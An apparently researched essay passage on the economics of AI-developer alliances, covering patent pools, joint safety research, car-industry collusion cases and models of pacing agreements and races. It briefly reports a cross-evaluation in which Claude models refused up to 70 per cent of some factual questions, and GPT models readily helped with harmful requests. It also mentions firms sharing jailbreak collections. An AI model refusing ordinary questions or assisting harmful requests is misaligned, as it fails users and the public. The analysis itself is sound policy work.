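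In colour film, the decline in patents coincided with a delay in a new product. Eastman Kodak and Technicolor had each been working on a way to shoot colour on a single strip of film, which would have replaced Technicolor's costly three-strip method. Work slowed after they pooled their patents in 1934. Outside firms sold colour processes of much lower quality during these years. Soon after court settlements dissolved the pool in 1948 and 1950, Kodak launched its single-strip film, and other companies developed many new processes based on it. The share of films made in colour rose from 20 per cent in 1950 to 58 per cent in 1954.

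### Pools that must license everyone

Since 1995, American antitrust guidelines have required patent pools to include only essential patents that aren't substitutes for one another. Modern pools must also license anyone who asks, at the price their own members pay. They are modeled on the 1997 pool for MPEG-2, a video compression standard. That pool began with 27 patents.

Vakili (2016), in *Collaborative promotion of technology standards and the impact on innovation, industry structure*, studied seven such pools formed between 1997 and 2004. After a pool formed, innovation that built on its standard rose by about 14 per cent compared with similar technologies. This rise isn't directly comparable with the 14 per cent fall in the 1930s, which was measured per pooled patent, and it isn't limited to firms outside the pool.

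Vakili also found that, among outsiders, companies that specialised in developing technology produced more of the new work. Most of the new entrants among these specialists were start-ups. Companies that both developed technology and manufactured products contributed less than before, and those that had already invested in related technology tended to turn to products that used the standard. Vakili's explanation is that a fixed standard guarantees that a specialist's component will work with other companies' products, so a start-up no longer needs to make everything itself.

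Even when members and outsiders pay the same fees, members have lower net costs because they share the pool's income. A member that receives half of that income gets back half of every fee it pays. Modern pools usually also have grant-back terms, which oblige licensees to license their improvements to the pool cheaply. If an outsider spends money to make its product better than its rivals' and then has to share the method with them, it may lose its advantage.

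Grant-backs may help explain why pools for optical discs had a different effect. Research on alliances had generally implied that a pool would help its members innovate. Joshi and Nerkar (2011), in *When do strategic alliances inhibit innovation by firms?*, found that both the patent owners and their licensees went on to produce fewer and weaker patents. Licensees are outsiders that chose to pay, so the study covers some outsiders, but not those that started work on the technology later. Its results can be consistent with Vakili's, because established firms can slow down while newcomers speed up. Lampe and Moser summarise a study by Flamm as finding more innovation in compact discs, based on qualitative evidence, but less in optical disc drives.

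Baron and Pohlmann's work on technology standards is mostly about firms that join pools. They describe a race to file patents before a pool forms, because an owner with more patents in the pool can expect more of the pool's income. Lampe and Moser found a similar jump of 9 per cent in the year before the 1930s pools began. A study that used that year as its baseline would exaggerate the later decline.

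The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, has a different purpose. It licenses patented drugs, at first for HIV, to companies that make cheap generic versions for poorer countries. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that licensing rose sharply and immediately when a drug entered the pool, but the effect on how many firms went on to sell it was much smaller. The generic manufacturers are outsiders, but the study measures licences and sales, not research. Lucy Xiaolu Wang found that generic supply grew and that clinical trials of the pooled drugs increased, both among insiders (the original brands' makers) and among outsiders such as public institutions. The patent owners can afford to offer these licences because they make most of their money in rich countries, where the licences generally don't apply. Competing AI developers that sell to the same customers would find it harder to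 offer such terms.

### Owners that refuse to join

Some outsiders own patents that the pool's customers need. Mattioli's *Patent Pool Outsiders* examines these owners because one that stays out can weaken the whole pool.

In the example of complementary patents, suppose there are three owners instead of two. Each earns 625 if none of them pool. If two form a pool, the third earns 1,111 and the members earn only 556 each. If all three join, each earns 833. As in the merger paradox, but with firms setting royalties instead of output, the third owner does best when the other two pool without it, and those two earn less than they would with no pool.

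A pool of this kind makes an essential patent outside it worth nearly twice as much. An outsider might therefore work harder to obtain patents that the pool's users can't avoid. This would look like more research in the field, but its purpose would be to collect fees on the technology rather than to improve it.

### Stopping, paying or changing direction

A firm outside a patent pool can stop work on the technology, pay for a licence and build on it, or put its effort into a different technology. The table shows these choices for an imaginary firm that starts with a research budget of 15.

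| Outsider's choice | Research in the pool's field | Research elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Stops | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Pays and builds on the technology | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Changes direction | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The firm's patents in the pool's field would fall by the same 90 per cent whether it had stopped inventing or moved to another field. A fall in one field therefore doesn't show that an outsider is making less total effort. The sewing machine evidence is so valuable because Lampe and Moser also looked at the substitute technology.

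Whether an outside firm pays for a licence or works on a substitute depends partly on whether there is a substitute worth developing. Firms left out of the sewing machine pool could work on the chain stitch instead of the lockstitch, but a company licensed by the glassware pool had no such option. A low fee on equal terms also favours taking a licence, but a grant-back clause, which gives the pool rights to the licensee's improvements, gives the licensee less reason to make them.

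When outside firms move their research to a different technology, the pressure on insiders can still fall. Chain-stitch machines competed with lockstitch machines for some customers, but they were worse, so research on them threatened the pool's members less than the same amount of research on lockstitch machines would have. The shift can also increase the pressure if the neglected technology turns out to have more room for improvement. Members that have pooled their patents in the older technology may then be slow to notice.

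### What carries over to AI

Applying this evidence to AI is an inference, because AI developers would mostly pool models, data, computing power and know-how, not patents. The distinction between complements and substitutes should still hold. If one company contributes data and another chips, they may build something neither could have built alone. If two companies with competing models agree to sell access to them only as a bundle, they stop competing with each other on price, and a small developer that builds on either model pays more.

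Legal risk should matter less to firms outside an AI alliance than it did to sewing machine companies outside the patent pool. A patent would stop an outsider from using a training method even if its own researchers had discovered it, but keeping the method secret wouldn't. An outsider could therefore keep working on the same kind of system as the alliance's members, while the sewing machine companies had to pay or risk a lawsuit to do so. So a closed alliance would be less likely to push outsiders into another technology, unless they also lacked the chips or data to compete.

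Unlike patents and models, computing power can't be used in two places at once. A pool's members can license a patent or a model to a hundred outsiders and still use it themselves, but if they rent out a tenth of their chips, they have a tenth fewer for their own training runs. An alliance built on data centres therefore gives up more by keeping a promise of equal access, so outsiders have more reason to doubt that promise.

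Model licence terms can have effects similar to those of the pools. In 2023, Meta released its Llama 2 model free to most companies, but firms with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission, and nobody could use its output to improve a competing language model. Meta alone owned Llama 2, so this wasn't a pool, but several owners could offer a shared model on the same terms. Small firms would then have good reason to build products on it and spend less on training their own general models, much as start-ups gathered around the standards that Vakili studied. Large outsiders would have to keep training their own models.

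An AI developer can probably also change direction faster than a Victorian sewing machine manufacturer could. Chips that train a general chatbot can usually train a coding or scientific model instead, whereas making a different sewing machine required new tools and patterns. If an alliance shuts a developer out of one market, the developer may spend almost as much as before, and the only visible change may be in the purpose of its next few models.

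## Joint safety research

An alliance that develops better chips or cheaper models usually gains by keeping its results from competitors, but keeping a safety result secret can hurt the firm that holds it. If an outsider's model helped somebody shut down a power grid, governments and customers might turn against every developer, including those that already knew how to prevent it. Insiders therefore have a reason to give safety research to outsiders, who can use it to make their systems safer, to move faster, or both.

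### What the outsider receives

The simplest case is a published result that only makes systems safer, such as a set of questions that tests whether a model would help a novice make a nerve agent. An outsider that runs the test may find a problem and fix it. Most customers won't notice the difference, so the outsider has no new reason to race. But it saves the cost of writing the test and can spend that money on something else.

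Other results make a system more useful as well as safer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Their aim was to give systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and its main competitors also adopted the method, which gave firms outside the collaboration a much better product for the same computing power.

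Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in 2023 that withholding the method would at best have slowed progress for a while and made later progress more abrupt. His argument is stronger the sooner others would have found the method themselves. If a competitor would have discovered it a year later, publication gave that competitor a gain of at most a year.

Research that helps a weaker outsider catch up can make everyone less careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race in which relative performance decides who wins, and safety spending reduces the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone. When safety measures reduce performance a lot, subsidies that bring the developers' capabilities closer together make the race less safe, because near-equal rivals neglect safety to get ahead. When the measures reduce performance only a little, near-equal rivals both stay safe. A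 shared method could narrow the gap between developers and reduce the performance they lose to safety, so its overall effect depends on which change is larger.

In the third case, the alliance keeps the results to itself. Members might advertise that their models pass a test nobody else can run, or a government might write that test into law. The outsider then has to reach the same standard with its own tools, which costs more.

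### When cheaper safety pays for more speed

Suppose an outsider has a budget of 100. It spends 80 on speed and 20 on safety, which buys 20 units of safety work. The insiders then publish tools that halve the cost of safety work.

| Outsider's choice | Spent on safety | Safety work obtained | Spent on speed | Speed spending per unit of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 20 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
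| Does the same safety work as before | 10 | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Keeps safety work in proportion to speed | 11.1 | 22.2 | 88.9 | 4 |
| Moves half the possible saving to speed | 15 | 30 | 85 | 2.8 |
| Spends the same on safety as before | 20 | 40 | 80 | 2 |

An outsider that moves half the saving to speed increases its racing effort by about 6 per cent and does 50 per cent more safety work. If danger depends on the ratio in the last column, the firm becomes less dangerous even though it races harder. It could move up to 89 per cent of the saving to speed without becoming more dangerous than at the start. If danger instead rises with the square of speed spending, because more capable systems can do much more damage, that limit falls to 79 per cent.

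How much of the saving the firm moves to speed depends on why it was spending on safety. If it only wants to meet a regulator's fixed requirement, it has no reason to do more than 20 units of safety work and can move the whole saving. If customers pay more for each improvement in safety, it may keep spending 20. The tools can also save time. A developer that now needs three weeks to test each model instead of six can release three weeks sooner without spending more on speed.

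Economists call this kind of response the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of required safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Later studies of seat belts generally found a much smaller effect or none, so a full offset shouldn't be the default assumption for AI developers either. But drivers aren't usually racing one another, so a lagging developer is under more pressure than they are to use what it saves to move faster.

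An experiment with human participants supports this concern. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The participants were individuals playing a game in which safety didn't become cheaper, so the experiment can't show how a company would divide the savings if it did. It does suggest that an outsider far behind the insiders would put more of those savings into speed than one close behind.

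If the insiders keep their tools to themselves, the effect on the outsider reverses. Suppose a new law requires 30 units of safety work from every developer, and an insider and an outsider each have a budget of 100. With the shared tools, the insider meets the requirement by spending 15 and has 85 left for speed. The outsider must spend the full 30 and has 70 left. The law applies equally to both, but it raises the insider's racing effort and cuts the outsider's, much as foreclosure would. If the insiders released their tools when the law took effect, the outsider could also spend 85 on speed.

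A private safety method that serves only as a selling point has a less certain effect on an outsider. The outsider may lose the customers who care most about safety, such as banks and hospitals, and then have less reason to spend on safety for the rest. It might spend the money on speed instead, to compete on performance, or it might shrink because it has fewer customers.

### Trust, and the cost of being careful alone

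An outsider may also be less careful than it would like because it expects its rivals to rush. Askell and colleagues, all listed under OpenAI when they wrote in 2019, treat this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to do better by rushing. They identify five things that make a company more likely to be careful:

- It is more confident that others will be careful.
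- It gains more when everyone is careful.
- It loses less if it turns out to be the only careful one.
- It gains less by rushing while others are careful.
- It loses more when everyone rushes.

The table applies this to an outsider, with made-up payoffs.

| Outsider's choice | Insiders are careful | Insiders rush |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 |
| Rushes | 6 | 3 |

If p is the chance that the insiders will be careful, the outsider expects 8p from being careful and 6p + 3(1 − p) from rushing, so it does better by being careful if p is above 60 per cent. If the insiders publish a method that makes caution easier and adds 1 to the outsider's payoff from being careful, whatever the insiders do, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. An outsider that puts p at 50 per cent would therefore switch from rushing to being careful, although it trusts the insiders no more than before.

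By the same calculation, a method that also makes products better can be dangerous. If it adds 1 to each payoff from being careful but 2 to each payoff from rushing, because a rushing firm can sell the better product sooner, the outsider needs to be 80 per cent confident in the insiders before it will be careful. The effect on the outsider depends on whether the method helps a careful firm more than a rushing one.

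Joint research can also raise p directly, but only if the project is public, so that outsiders can see what the insiders are working on. Askell and colleagues stress that companies that cooperate on safety can still compete in their other research. The practical obstacle they saw in 2019 was that companies find it hard to separate results, data and code from their product plans. They acknowledge that a company may be careless without intending to be, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its promises.

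Askell and colleagues cite two older programmes as evidence on whether cooperation works. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme asked its members to follow shared codes on safety and pollution. Askell and colleagues consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor it and impose sanctions.

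In a rare comparison of members with outsiders, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that Responsible Care members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than chemical firms that hadn't joined. The programme may not have caused the difference, because dirtier firms were more likely to join. But a firm could advertise its membership without improving as fast as its competitors, so an outsider that takes membership of an alliance as proof of caution could be mistaken.

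### Similar systems and early release

Choi and colleagues study when firms release their systems rather than how much they spend. In their model, two firms each have a system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system immediately and learn from experience, or test it for one period and release it if no problem appears. If a firm releases first and its system turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

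This example uses made-up numbers and assumes that tests find every problem. A safe system earns 100 a period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its owner 80, and each system has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases early and alone therefore loses 8 on average in the first period (40 per cent of 100 minus 60 per cent of 80). If both firms release early, they share the market and lose 4 each.

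A firm that goes first can make up for this loss later by keeping 72 per cent of the market instead of 50. The extra 22 percentage points matter only if both systems are safe, since otherwise the firms don't share the market in the second period. The systems are more likely to both be safe if their technologies are closely correlated, meaning that they tend to be safe or unsafe together.

| Correlation between the technologies | Chance that both are safe | Expected gain from going first | Result |
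|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3.5 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 28% | 6.2 | Each goes early only if it expects the other to |
| 1 | 40% | 8.8 | Both go early |

With no correlation, the gain doesn't cover even the shared loss of 4. At a correlation of 0.5, it covers the shared loss but not the loss of 8 from going alone. Neither firm would go early by itself, but fear of missing out can still start a race. When the technologies are identical, each firm does better by going early, whatever the other does. Both go early, neither gets ahead, and each ends up 4 worse off than if both had waited.

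Joint safety research might raise this correlation. This is an inference, since Choi and colleagues attribute the correlation to developers' reliance on the same few underlying models and do not model safety research. But if an outsider adopts the insiders' training methods and tests, its systems are more likely to share flaws with theirs, and all of the developers are more likely to miss the same warnings. The outsider might then be more tempted to release early, although the research was meant to make it careful.

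More accurate tests, by contrast, make firms more willing to wait in the version of the model with imperfect tests, because firms learn more by waiting. A shared test could therefore make systems more alike and still delay their release, if it were sufficiently more accurate than the tests the firms would otherwise have used.

The effect of correlation also depends on the danger and on the reward for going first. If the reward is small or the danger is fairly high, each firm may wait for the other to go first. Higher correlation then generally makes waiting more likely, because a firm learns more about its own system from its rival's experience. If the danger is higher still, neither firm goes early, whatever the correlation.

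Finally, joint research may make the systems safer. If it cut the chance of an unsafe system in the example from 60 to 50 per cent, early release would earn 10 on average, and both firms would profit from it. An earlier release by the outsider would then not be a mistake for the firms, but it could still be one for the public, which bears the harm that the firms don't have to pay for.

### What AI developers have shared

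The main alliance for AI safety work is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the same six members.

Few outside firms could join the Frontier Model Forum. According to its *Membership* page, the Forum asks for evidence that a company has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of commitment to safety, and a willingness to contribute to the Forum's work. The first condition excludes most small developers, which have the most to gain from tests they can't afford to design themselves.

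The Forum publishes reports on safety practices, and its AI Safety Fund pays for independent research. The Forum also runs a private channel, which its director, Meserole (2026), mentioned in written testimony to the US Congress. In March 2025, all the member companies signed an agreement to use the channel to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to misuse or break into them, and signs that a model could help with large-scale harm such as a biological attack.

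By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and had used the shared information to develop guidance and test data for questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum reasonably considers some of this material too sensitive to publish, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers as much as defenders. But this means that outside developers whose models have the same weaknesses aren't warned. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so small developers would still have to wait.

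OpenAI and Anthropic worked together in the summer of 2025, each running its own safety tests on the other's public models, and published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 model at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but was more concerned about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests.

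OpenAI and Anthropic remained fierce competitors throughout. In late July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. A firm outside the collaboration could read the published findings and look for the same faults in its own models, but it learned little that would help it build a more capable one.

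Alliance members may also share information that could slow outsiders down. A business blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. If this second-hand account is accurate, an alliance formed to share safety work was also reducing the spillover that fast followers depend on. A Chinese developer that could no longer copy these models might spend more on its own research.

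None of this shows how outsiders responded. The cross-evaluation measured model behavior and did not track any third company's budget or release dates. The Forum says in its update that information sharing supported its members' safety work, but it gives no figures for members or anyone else. Felstead notes that very few details of this sharing are public, so an independent researcher would struggle to establish even what members received and when.

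### Two warnings from the car industry

Joint safety work can also become an agreement to do less. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint programme to control smog from car exhausts. The companies had worked together on the problem since 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution equipment without charge.

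The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete on pollution control and to install new equipment only on dates they all accepted. For example, it claimed that for the 1962 model year they could have fitted cars across the country with a device that recycles engine fumes, but agreed to wait until 1963. Sharing the patents had already weakened each company's reason to invent something better, because its rivals could use the invention immediately for free.

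Companies outside the car industry ended the carmakers' delay in fitting exhaust controls. California law required the controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two devices. The carmakers told the state that they couldn't have the equipment ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964, California approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and within about two months the carmakers announced that they would fit their own systems to the 1966 models.

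The independents competed with the carmakers in pollution control but did not make cars, so they depended on their rivals to buy their devices. Once the carmakers had their own systems, the independents lost most of the market they had been working to supply. The Justice Department also alleged that the carmakers had agreed to value outside inventors' patents jointly, and to insist that each carmaker could license a patent on the best terms offered to any of the others. An inventor who might have had four buyers bidding against one another effectively faced one, and could expect to be paid less for a successful device.

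The case ended later in 1969 with a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) in which the companies admitted no wrongdoing. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment and from jointly appraising outsiders' patents. It also required them to license the patents covered by their agreement to anyone for free. Because there was no trial, no court tested the department's account of why the equipment came late.

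The second case concerned diesel cars in Europe, some of which clean their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution that removes harmful nitrogen oxides. Cleaning more thoroughly uses more fluid, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. According to the European Commission's account, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but coordinated to avoid competing on it.

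In July 2021, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) explains that the Commission reduced all the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel. The Commission identified the harm as the loss of cleaner cars that competition might have produced. Even a car that met every legal limit could be dirtier than it would have been without the agreement.

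Neither case includes a measurement of how competing carmakers outside the agreement responded, but their incentives are clear enough. When the insiders stop improving safety, an outsider no longer has to keep up and can put the money it would have spent on safety into speed or comfort. It could instead win customers by being safer, but only if they can see the difference and care about it, and diesel buyers can't see nitrogen oxides. California's law gave the independents another reason to try, because their success could force the carmakers to act even if no driver asked for cleaner exhaust.

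### Sharing tests without limiting safety

The carmakers' agreements did harm by restricting competition on safety. Open sharing of tests needn't do that, and the European Commission's competition department made a similar distinction in the diesel case. On the day of the decision (*Case AT.40178*, 2021), the department sent a letter listing joint work by the same companies that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives the department's view and isn't a formal ruling.

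Most important, members must be free to do better than the shared standard. The department accepted jointly written quality requirements for parts because each company could exceed them. It also accepted the companies' decision to focus their joint research on liquid cleaning systems, because each could still develop and sell other kinds. An AI equivalent would be a test that every member runs and any member can add to. If the members agreed not to test for longer than two weeks, or not to advertise a better score than the others, they would be doing what the carmakers did with the tanks.

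The information they exchange matters too. The carmakers could discuss where drivers would buy AdBlue, as long as they shared demand estimates only in anonymous, combined form. Exchanging their assumptions about how much AdBlue their cars would use was part of the cartel. AI developers can tell one another about a dangerous flaw without revealing when they will release their next model or how much they plan to spend on making it safe. Exchanging release dates would make it much easier for members of an alliance to wait for one another. That may be the purpose of a pacing agreement, but it isn't necessary for a safety test.

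The two kinds of work also differ in whether outsiders can use the results. The companies agreed on a standard filler neck, so any producer's bottle or pump would fit any of their cars. They also developed software together to control the flow of AdBlue, but each company set it up separately for its own models. A published AI test could work the same way, with developers using the same questions and scoring but deciding separately how to fix any problems they find. Under the 1955 patent agreement, the carmakers shared inventions with each other, but outsiders could not use them free of charge until the decree.

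An open safety test can limit safety even if developers never agree to limit it. If customers and regulators ask only whether a model has passed, a developer gains nothing by exceeding the pass mark and can put any further savings into speed. Publishing each model's score, instead of only a pass or fail, would give both insiders and outsiders a reason to keep improving. The scores would have to come from a body independent of the developers, and the test would have to change often enough that developers couldn't simply train their models to pass it.

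## Agreements to slow down

Unlike the European carmakers, who did harm by secretly waiting for one another, developers in a pacing agreement would slow down openly so that safety research could catch up with their systems. The danger is that a firm outside the agreement would also catch up with the developers in it.

### What the September proposal contained

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay:

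1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which he considers regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Regulation would bind American firms that had not joined an agreement,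 but Chinese developers would remain outside the limits unless the third step succeeded.

The endorsements were narrower than the headlines suggested, and none of Altman, Musk or Hassabis promised to limit speed. Altman promised to match the evaluator commitment. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

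In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. That month, Zvi listed new frontier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI #195*. Outside firms could therefore respond to a proposal, a promise about evaluators and one company's delayed training run, but there was no joint limit.

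Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the American lead over China. If democratic countries slow down by more than that, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, disputes this. The prediction assumes that developers outside an agreement will keep their speed whatever its members do. It would be wrong if an outsider chose to slow down once it had caught up, or couldn't keep its speed without the leaders' work to copy.

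### A race that a disaster can end

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated twelve days after Amodei's essay, examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research can handle, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

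In the model, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance by the same amount. Development costs nothing, so fear of disaster is the only reason to slow down.

Suppose a firm that races adds about 30 per cent a year to its own profit (α = 0.3) and takes about 20 per cent a year off its rival's (β = 0.2), while a firm that keeps to the threshold moves at half speed (g = 0.5). Each firm's profit then grows by about 10 per cent a year if both race and about 5 per cent if both keep to the threshold. The extra 5 percentage points from racing come with a yearly risk of disaster.

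If the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is a constant λ above the threshold, and r is the rate at which firms discount the future, two firms starting level on the threshold can expect

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) from pacing together
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) from racing together.

Both are multiples of current yearly profit. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here that is 0.05, or about a 5 per cent chance of disaster a year. If the risk instead rises with distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising risk does.

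A firm needs a stronger reason to slow down alone than to slow down with its rival. Its growth falls by (1 − g)α, or 15 per cent a year, with no slowdown by its rival to offset part of that loss. Slowing alone also reduces the danger only while the firm is ahead, because the leader's capability determines the risk. The two cutoffs, 0.05 and 0.15, divide the possible outcomes into three regions. The table assumes a discount rate of 0.2.

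| Effective hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

A pacing agreement matters most in the middle region. Below it, the firms would break the agreement, and above it, they would have good reason to slow down without one. In the middle, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, one firm's credible commitment is enough. In a numerical example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader whose rival always races would earn 1.5 per cent less by letting the rival catch up than by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing if neither expects the other to stop.

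Firms can sustain an agreement to slow down by threatening to race forever if anyone breaks it. OpenAI already has a milder condition in its 2025 safety rules, which let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). That competitor could be a firm outside the agreement, so one careless outsider could lead the firms inside to relax their restraint.

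Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Joint safety research could therefore make a pacing agreement easier to keep, provided that it raises the threshold and doesn't also make systems more capable. But if the risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, firms can still get stuck in a race even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

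### An alliance in front and an outsider behind

The model has two individual firms, but it can be applied to a pacing agreement by treating the alliance as the firm in front and the outsider as the one behind. This assumes that the alliance's members keep their promises to one another.

In the pacing equilibrium, the outsider races at full speed until it catches up with the alliance. The alliance may start waiting immediately, or first race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pause. Once both are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety research does. If safety research is too far behind, the alliance never waits, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it in danger for too long.

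A firm that is behind races in both equilibria, so an outsider racing during the slowdown does not mean that restraint has failed. The equilibria differ only in what the firm does after it catches up. Amodei expects the outsider to overtake at that point, whereas in the pacing equilibrium it slows down.

If the alliance is seven months ahead and moves at half speed, an outsider at full speed would catch up in fourteen months, or in seven if the alliance pauses completely. The insiders might not learn which equilibrium they were in for more than a year, and by then they would have lost their lead.

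The firms in the model agree about the hazard, but an outsider that thinks the hazard is small is less likely to slow down. With the numbers above, an outsider that put it at 3 per cent would rather keep racing after catching up, even if the insiders put it at 10 per cent. An outsider such as a government-backed developer might also value being ahead for its own sake.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes another two-player model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard goes as fast as it can. This outcome no longer occurs when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse. Having fewer chips doesn't have this effect. If that is right, showing Chinese developers evidence about accidents could slow them down more than export controls.

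The model also leaves out dangers from the firm that is behind. Its risk depends only on the leader's capability, so an outsider can race in second place without endangering anybody. In practice, a careless developer could cause a disaster with a weaker system.

### Progress that nobody outside can see

Everything so far assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that learn of a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret while its rival paces. With g at 0.5, eight months of secrecy produce a four-month lead, which the cheating firm keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

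The table shows how long the delay can be before cheating becomes worthwhile. It uses the same numbers as before, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.055 | 4 months |
| 0.06 | 8 months |
| 0.08 | 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 4.1 years |

Secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Delays of several months are realistic, because ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months.

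Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing progress before release. But an outsider could respond only if it learned what the evaluators had found and believed them. Amodei's evaluators would mainly check safety practices, so they might confirm that a company was careful without disclosing how capable its next model was. thezvi says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

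The insiders would find it at least as hard to check on an outsider that allowed no inspections. The New Indian Express column points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Even full access might not be enough to check compliance. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a limit on capability would be hard to check. A limit on the computing power used in research would be easier to check, but it would leave firms free to find more efficient methods.

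### When a few well-connected developers are careful

With more than two firms, a slowdown could also spread by imitation. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races among 100 to about 1,000 developers. Each developer either takes safety precautions, which take money and time, or ignores them and moves faster. Ignoring them can cause a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Higher-earning strategies spread as developers copy them.

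Suppose an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The prize is worth 100 times the number of rounds a safe developer would need to win it. The average payoffs per round, excluding safety costs and income earned along the way, are as follows.

| First developer | Second developer | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50 | 50 |
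| Unsafe | Safe | 75 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 37.5 | 37.5 |

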